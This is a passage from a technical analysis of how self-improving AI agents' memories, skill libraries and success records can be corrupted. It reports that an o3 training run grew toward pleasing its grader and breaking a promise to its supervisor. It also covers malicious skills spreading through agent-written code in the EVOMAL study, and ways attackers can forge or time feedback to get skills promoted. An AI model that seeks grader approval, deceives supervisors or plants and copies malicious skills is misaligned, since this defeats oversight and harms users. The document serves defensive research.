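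Better notes rarely led to success. The agent solved 3 of the 16 stuck tasks with the extracted failures and 2 with its memory wiped before each attempt. Memory directly harmed the agent on those two tasks, because it solved each on the first attempt without its notes but had needed seven and eight attempts with them. It failed the other 14 even without notes, so false memories weren't its only problem. A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its notes but also solved only two tasks.

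Wrong explanations can affect success records because many agents use explanations to decide what caused a failure. If the model that does this in *Memento-Skills* picks the wrong skill to rewrite, the faulty skill stays unchanged and a working one may get worse.

Useful lessons can also mislead if they are too broad. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that many self-written lessons helped on similar tasks but caused errors on tasks that only looked similar. These errors accumulated as the agent added lessons, particularly when it kept a lesson because it had improved the episode it came from. Some of that improvement may be luck. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that at least half of the accepted gains were within the variation between repeated tests of an unchanged system.

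### Copies that outlive the original

Agents that write their own skills often use existing ones as templates, so a flaw in one skill can spread to others. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such flaws spread. The experiment starts with an attack, but the agent then spreads the flaw through its normal way of working.

Wu and colleagues added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 harmless ones, then gave coding agents 153 real software problems, asking for a reusable tool each time. The agents could read the skills they retrieved but couldn't run them. Agents wrote and stored a new skill containing the malicious code on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on which of six models they used. By the end, the libraries held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as at the start. The planted skills had features that encouraged copying. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code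 on 41.8% of tasks with those features and still did so on 11.1% without them.

In a longer experiment, Wu and colleagues removed the planted skills after the first round and let the agents' own skills gradually replace the rest of the library. The malicious code persisted with three of the six models. Qwen3-Coder-Next was still copying it on 68% of tasks in the fifth round, more than when the planted skills had stayed in place. The copying stopped almost at once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7, and faded slowly with GPT-OSS-120B.

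Wu and colleagues explain the difference with the kind of calculation that epidemiologists use for infections. The average number of new copies that each copy produces per round is

ρ = c × q × φ

where *c* is the chance that the agent copies the skill once it has retrieved it, *q* is how often it retrieves the skill in a round, and *φ* is the share of new skills that remain in the library. If *ρ* is above 1 the copies can keep spreading, and if it is below 1 they die out. DeepSeek copied most readily, but its new skills were so specific to one task that later tasks rarely retrieved them. Qwen wrote general-purpose helpers that kept coming up. The formula isn't fully reliable, since it wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's copies would persist. Wu and colleagues think this is because its copies crowded each other out of the search results.

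The experiment required agents to create a new skill for every task, so they had more opportunities to copy than agents that mostly reuse existing skills. But even outside this setup, deleting a bad skill probably isn't enough if other skills descend from it. In the experiment, a blocklist of the planted names caught none of the 275 copies because the agents had given them new names.

Wu and colleagues propose keeping every agent-written skill out of the searchable library until a trusted curator signs it. This stops unreviewed copies from producing more copies, but the agent can learn only as fast as the curator reviews skills. They also tested a short standing instruction not to copy code of this kind, which cut the rate to 6.7% or less without a significant loss in completed tasks.

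### Why copies are not fresh support

The same copying can make a flawed skill look well supported. If nine skills in a library use the same step, the step looks like standard practice, even if eight of them are copies of the ninth and the step has only one source. Likewise, a wrong memory still has only one source after the agent has reused it in five later answers and marked it correct each time.

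An agent can become overconfident in a memory by treating repeated passes from the same grader as independent evidence. Suppose that a memory has a 60% chance of being right, and that the grader passes 90% of right memories (its sensitivity) and 41% of wrong ones (its leniency). A pass is then 0.90 / 0.41, or about 2.2, times as likely for a right memory as for a wrong one. One pass raises the chance that the memory is right from 60% to 77%, and five passes with independent errors would raise it to 99%. But if the grader has a blind spot that would make it pass this particular mistake every time, the other four passes add no evidence. The chance stays at 77%, while an agent that counts all five passes as independent puts it at 99%.

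A system can avoid inflating its own record by logging what the agent had read when it wrote each memory or skill, then counting entries with a common origin as one source. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) applies a similar rule in auditing agents' memories, where earlier memories don't count as independent evidence for claims that come from the same history. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents can track their evidence, argues that each memory should include a record of where it came from and what it later influenced. An operator who finds a bad entry can then use that record to find the later entries that drew on it.

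A copied skill can still provide new evidence if the agent runs it on a new task and something other than the agent confirms the result. The existence of the copy doesn't count as new evidence, nor does another pass from the same grader.

Labelling entries as self-written isn't enough either. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, labels showing a record's source had no effect unless they correlated with whether the record was true. A rule that admitted new records based on consistency made things worse, because most of the store was already false and the rule favoured the majority.

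### Agents whose weights are trained

When an agent learns by changing its weights, it may learn to optimize for the grader's approval instead of the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*, meaning that the model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that optimizes for approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for the task whenever the grader rewards good work.

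To separate the two, they changed what the model believed by training two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference rather than the users'.

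They applied this test to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership grew during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The same method also affected honesty. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results:

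| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it thought the grader wanted. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. The same comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed a smaller rise, from 2 points to 15.

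The evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. But no attacker was involved, and OpenAI had not set out to teach the model to please its grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows a simple way this can happen. In a small simulated learner, a trait spread during training if it tended to appear alongside good work, even though the reward never depended on it.

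Reward-seeking can also raise the grader's leniency, which the feedback model treats as fixed. If an agent learns which mistakes the grader tends to miss, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will be of that kind, so leniency will rise even though the grader hasn't changed. A success record gathered while the agent knows what the grader rewards is then weak evidence of how the agent will behave once it is promoted to work without a grader.

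## Does holding back sudden bursts of feedback help?

An agent that grades itself too generously does so on every run, so its inflated feedback arrives at the usual pace. People who file false reports, however, often send many at once. To defend against this, an operator can use *burst quarantine*, which withholds an unusual surge of feedback from the success record until someone has checked it.

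Most of the evidence for the idea comes from online reviews, where researchers have used timing to find fakes for more than a decade.

### Timing in review fraud

Researchers turned to the timing of reviews partly because many reviewers leave little else to study. Xie, Wang and colleagues found in *Review Spam Detection Via Temporal Pattern Discovery* (2012) that more than 90% of the reviewers in their data had written only one review. The data came from the shop-rating site resellerratings.com, according to Sandulescu and Ester's *Detecting Singleton Review Spammers Using Semantic Similarity* (2015).

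A single review has no history to compare it with, but a group of reviews can form a pattern over time. Xie and colleagues observed that ordinary reviewers arrive at a steady rate unrelated to their ratings. A paid campaign brings a burst of reviews with ratings skewed in the same direction. Their method therefore tracks a shop's number of reviews, its average rating and the share of its reviews that come from one-time reviewers. It flags periods when all three change together so that a person can inspect them.

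Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection*, studied 210,761 Amazon reviews of software. They divided each product's history into two-week periods, smoothed the review counts into a curve and looked for peaks above the product's average, finding 10,251 bursts. Because a television advert can also cause a burst of genuine reviews, they assumed that most reviewers in a burst are of the same kind, either fake or genuine. They linked reviewers who had appeared in the same bursts, and treated a reviewer as more suspicious if the reviewers linked to them were suspicious. They also took other behaviour into account, such as having few verified purchases or writing near-identical reviews.

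Three employees of an online shop then judged 50 reviewers the method had labelled as spammers. On average, they agreed with the label for 38. They considered only one of 50 reviewers labelled "genuine" to be a spammer. When Fei and colleagues used only the links and the purchase records, the judges agreed with 28 of 50 spammer labels, so the other behavioural evidence helped considerably. All 4,465 reviewers had posted in a burst, but the full method labelled only 508 of them (11%) as spammers, so appearing in a burst is weak evidence by itself. Fei and colleagues did not measure how many spammers the method missed.

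Li, Fei and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*, used a much larger dataset of 2.76 million restaurant reviews from the Chinese site Dianping. Their model uses only each person's posting times. The researchers assume that reviewers switch between an active state, with short gaps between reviews, and an inactive state, with long ones. The model learns how spammers and genuine reviewers differ in their gaps and in how they switch. It detected 85.41% of "raised" accounts, which spammers run normally for a while to build a good reputation before posting fake reviews from them.

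Li and colleagues also used timing to find groups of accounts. They linked two accounts each time both were in their active state and reviewed the same restaurant within three days, a pattern they call *co-bursting*. Grouping accounts by these links gave a purity of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for links based on reviewing the same restaurants at any time. Purity is the share of accounts that match the majority label in their group, so it can be high just because one label is common, but the gain over the older kind of link is still informative. The labels came from Dianping's filter, so these results measure how well the model agrees with the filter, and any fakes the filter missed count as genuine.

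### Quarantine step by step

For an agent's success record, the procedure would work like this:

1. Estimate the normal rate of reports for each skill, λ, from a period that the operator trusts.
2. Count the reports in each new window, such as a day, and calculate the probability of a count at least that high at the normal rate.
3. If the probability is below a chosen limit, move the window's reports out of the score and into a holding area, along with their provenance.
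4. Look for confirmation that doesn't depend on the people who sent the reports, such as server logs or a trial restore from a backup.
5. Return the reports that check out to the score and discard the false ones. Keep the rest out.

The simplest model for step 2 is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. Under this model, the probability of *n* or more reports in a window is

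P(N ≥ n) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

where the sum runs over *k* from 0 to *n* − 1.

The backup skill gets two honest reports a day. If an attacker adds ten false successes on one day, the count rises to 12. At the normal rate, the probability of 12 or more is about 1.4 in a million, so almost any limit would catch it. The score then stays at 12/20, or 0.60, instead of rising to about 0.73. Only two of the 12 reports are honest, so the reviewer can discover the attack by checking any three.

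The operator must quarantine a burst of reports before the agent learns from them. This is easy with a stored count, because the operator can leave reports out and add them later. It is harder when the feedback trains a model. Cursor can update its model several times a day, so a test that waits for a full day's count could finish after the reports have changed the weights. An attacker also doesn't need a burst if three false records are enough to alter a skill.

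### Attacks that are slow enough to look normal

An attacker who knows about the daily test can spread the false reports over several days. Two false reports a day raise the backup skill's average to four a day, but four or more reports arrive on about 14% of ordinary days. A daily test strict enough to catch this attack would also hold back honest feedback about once a week.

A cumulative test handles slow attacks better because it adds up small excesses over many days. For the backup skill, the operator could keep a running total

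Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 3)

where *xₜ* is the number of reports on day *t*. On ordinary days *xₜ* averages two, so the total tends to fall by one a day until it reaches zero. With two false reports a day it tends to rise by one. If the operator sets the alarm at 15, the test catches the attack after about 15 days on average. If honest reports really did follow the Poisson model at two a day, false alarms would occur less than once in 250 years on average.

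The table compares the two tests for an attack that starts when the record stands at 12 successes in 20, assuming that honest reports continue at their usual rate. The daily test flags any count with a probability below 1 in 1,000, which here means nine or more reports.

| False successes per day | Days until the score reaches 0.80 | False reports needed | Chance that the daily test flags the attack by then | Average days until the cumulative test flags it |
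|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 22 | 100% | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 86% | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 42% | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 28% | 8 |
| 2 | never | – | – | 15 |

An attacker who slows down needs more false reports, because honest ones keep arriving. At two false reports a day, the score approaches 0.80 without reaching it, and is about 0.75 when the cumulative test raises the alarm. On these assumptions, the test usually raises the alarm in time for every attack that could get this skill promoted.

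If the promotion threshold were lowered to 0.70, one false success a day would get the skill there in 20 days. The daily average would then be three, so the running total would not tend to rise and the test would usually miss the attack.

The operator also has to know the normal rate of reports. If 20 reports arrive in ten days, the operator would estimate two a day, but the true rate could easily be three. In that case the daily test would flag honest days about 16 times as often as intended, and the cumulative test would raise a false alarm every few months. A new skill has no history, so an attacker who starts on its first day can make four reports a day look normal.

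Updating the estimate of the normal rate can also defeat the cumulative test. Suppose the operator recalculates the rate each day from the previous seven days and subtracts one and a half times that rate instead of a fixed 3. When two false reports a day begin, the total rises by an average of 1 on the first day and about 0.6 on the second. From the fourth day it tends to fall, because the false reports have raised the estimate. After a week the system treats four reports a day as normal, and the attacker can add two more a day without making the total rise on average. The operator can avoid this by estimating the rate only from reports a person has confirmed, or by requiring a person to approve any increase.

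Whether monitoring catches a burst also depends on which statistic it tracks. *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals* (Ye, Kumar and Akoglu, 2016) describes a game app that received four surges of four- and five-star reviews, exactly seven weeks apart. A cumulative test on the app's average rating caught only the first two surges, while a test on the number of positive reviews caught all four. An average becomes harder to move as reviews accumulate, so an operator who watches only a skill's average score could miss a later attack. Ye and colleagues had no list of known attacks to check against. They found this case by inspecting the products their method ranked as most suspicious, so it doesn't show how often the method is wrong.

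### When the surge is honest

Ye and colleagues' method also flagged an app that makes the sound of a whip. This happened because the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory* featured the app in an episode broadcast on 8 March 2012, and viewers began downloading and reviewing it the next day.

An agent's feedback has similar surges. Ten teams might run the backup skill on the day before a software release, or an outage might lead everyone to report the same failure. The figure of 1.4 in a million leaves out such days. If one day in 20 were a release day with an average of ten reports, and the other days were quiet enough to keep the overall average at two, twelve or more reports would arrive on about 1.5% of days, or once every nine or ten weeks. That is about 10,000 times as often as the simple model predicts.

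Real reviewers don't fit the simple model of a single constant rate either. On Dianping, the gaps between one person's reviews clustered around 12 minutes and 24 days. Li and colleagues suggest that promotions and holidays cause some of the genuine reviews posted at the faster pace.

False alarms also become more frequent as an agent gains skills. Even if the Poisson model were right, a daily limit of nine reports would produce a false alarm about once in 11 years for one skill that receives two reports a day. An agent with 235 such skills, the size of the larger *Memento-Skills* library, would have one about every 18 days. Someone has to review each alarm, and a reviewer who keeps finding honest feedback may start to release everything without looking.

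Because a surge can be honest, Ye and colleagues treat it as an alarm and then look for other changes around the same time. They check whether the reviews come from new accounts, whether the ratings are unusually alike and whether the gaps between reviews are unusually regular. A rise in complaints can also suggest that a surge is honest. The whip app's surge brought more negative reviews along with the positive ones, as real users usually do. But attackers can imitate this. In a suspected campaign for hair products on the Indian shopping site Flipkart, most of the reviews gave three or four stars, and Ye and colleagues think the mixture was camouflage.

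An agent's operator also knows how often the skill ran. A real release brings more runs as well as more reports, while invented reports don't increase the number of runs. The test in step 2 should therefore compare reports with runs as well as with the calendar. Amazon's verified-purchase label, which Fei and colleagues used as their strongest sign of a genuine reviewer, similarly ties a review to a recorded purchase. An attacker could still run the skill and lie about the result, but each false report would then take more effort.

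### Burying a true complaint

A quarantine that holds every report from a busy day lets attackers block true complaints. Suppose the backup skill deletes the last good copy of some data and six people report it on the same day. Six reports are unusual but below the limit of nine. An attacker who wants the skill to keep running adds five more reports of any kind. The count is now 11, so the system quarantines all of them, including the six true complaints.

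If successes and failures are counted separately, as Ye and colleagues do with positive and negative reviews, a flood of false successes does not affect the complaints. But the attacker can send false complaints instead, so that the true ones look like part of a coordinated campaign against the skill.

Quarantined praise and warnings should therefore have different effects. Praise should have no effect while it is held, because waiting only delays the skill's promotion. Held warnings should stay out of the score but still pause unattended use of the skill until someone has looked at them. Weber and Taneja likewise make demotion easier than promotion.

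Whether pausing is worthwhile depends on how much work it adds and how much harm it could prevent. If approving deletions by hand for a day takes an hour of someone's time and a lost backup takes 200 hours to repair, pausing for the day is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is true is above 1 in 200. The chance will usually be higher than that, even when the cluster of complaints looks suspicious.

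This policy lets an attacker shut down a useful skill with false warnings, much as false or overbroad judgements of harm can make an agent refuse legitimate work. Pausing the backup skill is an inconvenience, but pausing a skill that installs security updates is dangerous and may be the attacker's goal. The operator of such a skill could keep it running under supervision while someone investigates. It also helps to review warnings by their content rather than their number. A report that a particular restore failed on a particular day is easy to check, however many false reports surround it.

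### Quarantine in existing memory software

Some developers have already put burst rules into memory software for agents. Mnemo, an open-source memory database, gives each new memory an anomaly score and treats it as anomalous at 0.5 or above. Mnemo's *poisoning.rs*, the file that contains the rules, adds these amounts:

| Sign of trouble | Added to the score |
|---|---|
| Importance far from the agent's average | 0.3 |
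| Text much longer or shorter than the agent's average | 0.3 |
| Sudden burst of new memories | 0.4 |
| Typical wording of a prompt injection | 0.5 |
| Content statistically unlike the agent's other memories (optional check) | 0.5 |
| Phrases such as "from now on, always" in outside content | 0.6 |

A burst adds only 0.4, so the system would flag it only if there were a second sign, such as an unusual length. This is a reasonable way to avoid quarantining surges of honest feedback, and it resembles Ye and colleagues' use of supporting evidence. But false success reports of ordinary length and importance would get through however fast they arrived.

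The burst rule does nothing. According to a comment in the code, it should respond when an agent writes memories at more than three times its normal rate over the last minute. But the code checks only whether less than one second has passed since the agent's profile last changed, and it first rounds any time under one second up to one second, so the condition can never be true. The same lines appear in Mnemo 0.4.4. The developers have since released version 0.5.28 and may have corrected the rule.

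A corrected version would still have gaps. The rule applies only to agents with more than ten memories, which leaves new agents unprotected. It also counts everything an agent writes, so it could miss a burst of reports about one skill if the agent was busy with other work.

Another memory library, hirn, focuses on handling records after they enter quarantine. Its *security.rs* file stores the original record, the reason for holding it, who reviewed it and when. A record can be pending, approved, rejected or "rolled back", which means someone reversed an earlier approval. Reviewers make mistakes, so operators need a way to remove a released batch if they later learn it was false.

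hirn also limits an agent that sends more than five records into quarantine within five minutes. It counts each agent separately, so an attacker with ten agents could have 50 records quarantined in that time without reaching the limit. The rule could also punish a victim. If an attacker plants suspicious text where an honest agent will read it and save it, that agent may be the one that hirn restricts.

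Neither library includes evidence of how well its rules work against false feedback. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of burst quarantine in an agent's learning loop. *When Should Agents Remember?* comes closest, but its method decides whether to keep a lesson by trying to prove it wrong, regardless of when the lesson arrived. A proper test would replay a real stream of feedback, including release days and outages, and add false reports at different rates. It would measure how many risky skills were still promoted, how long honest reports waited, and how many true warnings were quarantined.

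## What does a confidence lower bound guarantee, and when does it fail?

A confidence lower bound keeps a skill's score low until enough trials support it, whereas burst quarantine acts on the timing of feedback.

A standard confidence lower bound is the Wilson bound. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) recommended it to web developers who rank items by user ratings, and some agent developers now apply it to skills.

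### How the bound works

The Wilson lower bound is

L = [p̂ + z²/(2n) − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *n* is the number of trials, *p̂* is the observed success rate (successes divided by *n*), and *z* sets how cautious the bound is. The usual setting of 1.96 is meant to keep the chance of the bound exceeding the true success rate at 2.5%.

The formula gives the lowest true success rate that could plausibly have produced the record. If a skill's true rate is *p*, the observed rate over *n* trials typically differs from *p* by about one standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/n). *L* is the lowest *p* for which the observed rate is no more than *z* standard deviations above *p*. If every trial succeeds, the formula simplifies to n/(n + z²), so with *z* = 1.96 a single success gives 1/4.84, or 0.21.

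| Record | Success rate | With the constants that Tang and colleagues add | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 50 of 55 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.39 |

The lower bound exceeds a skill's true success rate for about 2.5% of records if four conditions hold. The skill must have the same chance of success on every run, the runs must be independent, the reports must be true, and the operator must fix the number of trials in advance. The bound does not measure the rate of rare harms.

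Even then the 2.5% is approximate, and badly wrong for very short records. A skill with a true rate of 0.20 has a 20% chance of succeeding on its first run, which gives it a bound of 0.21, above its true rate. An exact version avoids this by finding the true rate at which a record this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time. It gives bounds of 0.025 for one success in one run, 0.69 for ten in ten and 0.93 for 50 in 50. An operator who promotes skills after a handful of runs should use the exact version.

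The bound also delays good skills. A skill that works 90% of the time needs about 62 reports before its Wilson bound reaches 0.80, which takes a month at two reports a day. A skill that works 85% of the time needs about 246 reports, or four months.

### Upper bounds for exploration

Some agents do the opposite and favour whatever they have tested least. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives the classic rule, which chooses the option with the highest value of

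estimated reward + √(2 log t / n)

where *t* is the number of choices made so far and *n* is how often the agent has chosen this option. The added term is an upper confidence bound's bonus for uncertainty. An agent that only ever chose the best-looking option could abandon a good one after an unlucky start. With honest rewards, the total loss from choosing inferior options under this rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices.

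*RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule to decide which stored lessons an agent reads during training. Each lesson has a usefulness score between 0 and 1 and a bonus of √(ln N / n), where *N* counts all retrievals and *n* counts retrievals of that lesson. After 100 retrievals, a lesson retrieved once gets a bonus of 2.15, while one retrieved 50 times gets 0.30. The ranking also depends on similarity to the task, but between equally relevant lessons, the newer one would rank higher.

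Choosing lessons by an upper bound makes sense in a simulated shop or a puzzle game, where a bad lesson causes one failed attempt, which then lowers its score. It makes less sense for tasks like deleting backups, where the damage may be permanent. It also helps attackers, because a planted lesson gets its first trial without any faked positive feedback. An operator can use an upper bound to choose which lessons to test in a sandbox and a lower bound to decide which ones to promote.

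### Luck in agent learning

Even honest feedback is partly luck, and agents that learn by writing lessons can turn one lucky or unlucky run into a rule. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured this in a preregistered study in October 2026. Each of its 256 invented tasks offered two tools, each with a log of 180 to 365 past runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80–93% of its runs and the worse one in 50–70%.

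A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the experimenter assigned whether it succeeded or failed. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full log, the latest result and one memory, and named the tool it would use next. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers.

After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time if they had read the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% if they had read an irrelevant memory. The lesson contained no evidence about the tools that the models didn't already have. The effect was about four times as large when the log did not state that failures were independent. In those cases a recent failure could reasonably suggest a fault, so some of the 11.6% may be caution rather than error.

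The rate varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading the failure lesson, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound before its outcome was known reduced the average to 7.5%. Using a single neutral instruction for both outcomes, with the option to say that nothing needed to change, reduced it to 3.1%.

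A bound based on counts would have changed less after the same event. If the better tool had 162 successes in 180 runs, one more failure would lower its Wilson lower bound only from 0.85 to 0.84.

Lucky successes did little harm in this experiment. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models given the resulting lesson chose that tool 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for models given an irrelevant memory. But these models could see the log, and many agents have no log to check a lesson against.

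*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a lucky success affected later tasks. The agent answered questions about distances using a map website that sometimes failed to load. When the site didn't load, the agent estimated the straight-line distance with a formula. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method as a lesson. The earlier the lesson entered memory, the more often the agent used it on later tasks.

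One study tested two memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three sets of web tasks, running each experiment three times. On 180 tasks involving the GitLab website, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. This is moderate evidence, because three runs give only a rough measure of variation and each no-memory baseline appears in two comparisons. The memory writer received the true result of every task, so a lenient grader can't explain the differences.

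ReasoningBank's effect also depended on the order of the tasks. In the usual order, it raised the success rate on the WebArena tasks by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. In two shuffled orders, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points on average. Someone who saw only a single run in the usual order could wrongly conclude that the agent was improving.

### Records that break the assumptions

A lower bound can also mislead when the chance of success changes, as it does when those web tasks are run in their usual order. The agent without memory solved about 75% of the earliest tasks but fewer than 40% of those after the first 150, because the easier ones came first. An agent that solved 75 of its first 100 tasks would have a lower bound of 0.66, which would be a fair estimate for similar tasks but well above its success rate on the later ones.

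Linked reports make the bound too high because they contain less evidence than the same number of independent reports. Suppose that 50 success reports come from five teams, and that each team's ten runs all succeeded for the same reason, such as an unusually empty disk. Counting the reports as 50 independent trials gives a bound of 0.93, while counting each team as one trial gives 0.57.

Biased grading is worse because more runs don't correct it. The lenient grader records the backup skill's success rate as 0.84 instead of 0.60, so the lower bound would pass 0.80 after about 320 runs.

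Forged reports break the guarantee most directly. An attacker needs 54 false successes to raise the backup skill's lower bound from 0.39 to the promotion threshold of 0.80, changing its record from 12 of 20 to 66 of 74. Only 20 false successes were needed to reach the same threshold under the plain success rate.

With the bound, an attack at four false successes a day takes about 43 days and 172 false reports, up from ten days and 40. The delay gives other defences, such as the cumulative test, more time to work.

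A new skill has no honest failures to outweigh, so an attacker can push its lower bound past 0.80 with 16 false successes and past 0.90 with 35. The bound accounts only for chance, not for false reports. An unreliable skill would rarely get 35 successes and no failures by chance, so the bound is high even when all 35 are forged.

### Assuming that some reports are false

An operator can also make the bound account for forgery by assuming that up to *b* of the successes are false. The operator subtracts *b* from both the number of successes and the number of trials, then applies the Wilson formula to get a corrected score. If the attacker has filed at most *b* false successes, the corrected score is no higher than the bound computed from the honest reports alone.

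An attacker needs one more report for each report this correction assumes to be false. The correction also delays honest skills, as the table shows for a threshold of 0.80.

| Assumed false successes (*b*) | False successes needed to promote the backup skill | Reports needed by an honest skill that works 90% of the time | Time at two reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 62 | 31 days |
| 10 | 64 | 91 | 46 days |
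| 20 | 74 | 118 | 59 days |
| 50 | 104 | 195 | 98 days |

If *b* is 50, a newcomer's first 50 successes don't count. The value of *b* also has to be based on a real limit on how many reports one party can file, such as an influence cap, because no value is safe if an attacker can open unlimited accounts.

More data doesn't solve the problem if the number of false reports grows with the total. Suppose that 10% of all reports may be false. A skill that works 80% of the time would have a recorded success rate of 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1, or 0.82, if all the false reports were successes. A skill that works 91.1% of the time would have the same recorded rate, 0.9 × 0.911, if they were all failures. If a share *ε* of reports can be false, skills whose true rates differ by as much as ε/(1 − ε) can produce identical records, so no formula applied to the counts can tell them apart, however many reports there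 are.

A similar limit applies to an agent that learns by choosing between options, which theorists call a *bandit problem*. Suppose one of two tools always works, the other never does, and an attacker makes the first *C* results all look like failures. During those trials, the agent sees the same results whichever tool works. Whatever rule it follows, in at least one of the two possible cases it will pick the bad tool at least half the time on average, losing at least *C*/2 successes. No learning rule, including one that uses confidence bounds, can avoid this loss unless the agent has evidence the attacker doesn't control.

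### Checking until it passes

The Wilson guarantee applies to one check at a sample size chosen in advance. A live system is more likely to recalculate the bound after each report and promote the skill as soon as it passes, which gives a bad skill many chances to pass by luck.

If a skill's true success rate is exactly 0.80 and the operator checks once, after 100 reports, there is about a 2.5% chance that the lower bound will be at or above 0.80. If the operator checks after every report, the chance that the bound reaches 0.80 at some point in the first 100 reports rises to about 10%. With no limit on the number of checks, the bound is certain to reach 0.80 eventually.

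Rewriting a skill and restarting its record has a similar effect. If an agent tries 20 versions that all have a true rate of 0.80 and checks each once after 100 reports, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

Statisticians solve the first problem with *confidence sequences*, which are bounds that stay valid however often someone checks them and whenever they stop. One way to build them is with a betting test. Nakayashiki used such a test, once at the end of the experiment, to confirm the main result. A version for promotion would start each skill with a stake of 1 and bet against the claim that its true success rate is 0.80 or lower:

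- After a success, multiply the stake by 1.125.
- After a failure, halve it.
- Promote the skill if the stake reaches 40.

If the true rate is 0.80, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. At lower rates it shrinks. Such a stake has at most a 1 in 40 chance (2.5%) of ever reaching 40, even if the system checks it after every report. This limit still holds if the chance of success varies between runs, as long as it never exceeds 0.80 given what has happened so far.

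This test takes longer, since a skill that works 90% of the time needs about 100 reports for its stake to reach 40, compared with 62 reports under the Wilson bound. Each new version of a skill would still need a stricter target than the last, to account for repeated attempts. The test also doesn't protect against forged reports, because 32 false successes in a row raise a new skill's stake past 40.

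The machine learning library Vowpal Wabbit already uses this kind of bound. Its documentation page *Epsilon Decay (Nonstationary Exploration)* describes running several models side by side, with one making the decisions. The software periodically compares the others with that model using confidence sequences and replaces it if one of them proves better. The same approach would suit SkillClaw, which compares new and current skills every night and so has a new chance each night to accept a skill that did better only by luck.

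### Four designs

The flynn agent library has used the Wilson bound to rank skills. Its package *learn* (2026) counts how often an agent recalled a skill and how many of those runs succeeded. According to the documentation, a skill that succeeded in its only run should not outrank one that succeeded in 50 of 55. At a *z* of 1.96, their scores are 0.21 and 0.80. The package appeared in version 0.1.2 in July 2026, but the library's latest version no longer includes it.

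The formula can't correct for wins credited to the wrong skills. If an agent recalls three skills in a successful run, all three get a win, including any that contributed nothing. An attacker's skill could build a good record just by being recalled in runs that succeed because of other skills.

The package also uses the lower bound to retire skills, which is questionable. A skill with three wins in five uses has a lower bound of 0.23 and an upper bound of 0.88, so the low score mostly reflects the small sample. The package guards against this by requiring a minimum number of uses before retirement. Retiring a skill only when its upper bound is low would address the problem more directly.

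Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, score agents rather than skills. When two agents write conflicting facts to a shared memory, their system weighs how recent each claim is, how strong its evidence is and how often the agent that wrote it has been right. For high-stakes decisions, it uses the Wilson bound on the agent's record. Only outcomes judged by someone outside the agents can change that record. The system keeps a separate record for each subject area, so being right about coding doesn't make an agent more trusted on medicine.

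Trust also drifts back towards 0.5, halving the remaining distance every 30 days. An inactive agent at 0.90 falls to 0.70 after a month, which is reasonable, since old evidence may no longer apply. But an inactive agent at 0.10 rises to 0.30 after a month and 0.40 after two, so a dishonest agent can recover much of its standing by waiting.

Reducing the weight of old evidence would avoid this. If the system halved both successes and trials each month, a record of 45 in 50 would become 22.5 in 25, and its lower bound would fall from 0.79 to 0.72. The lower bound for a record of 5 in 50 would fall from 0.04 to 0.03.

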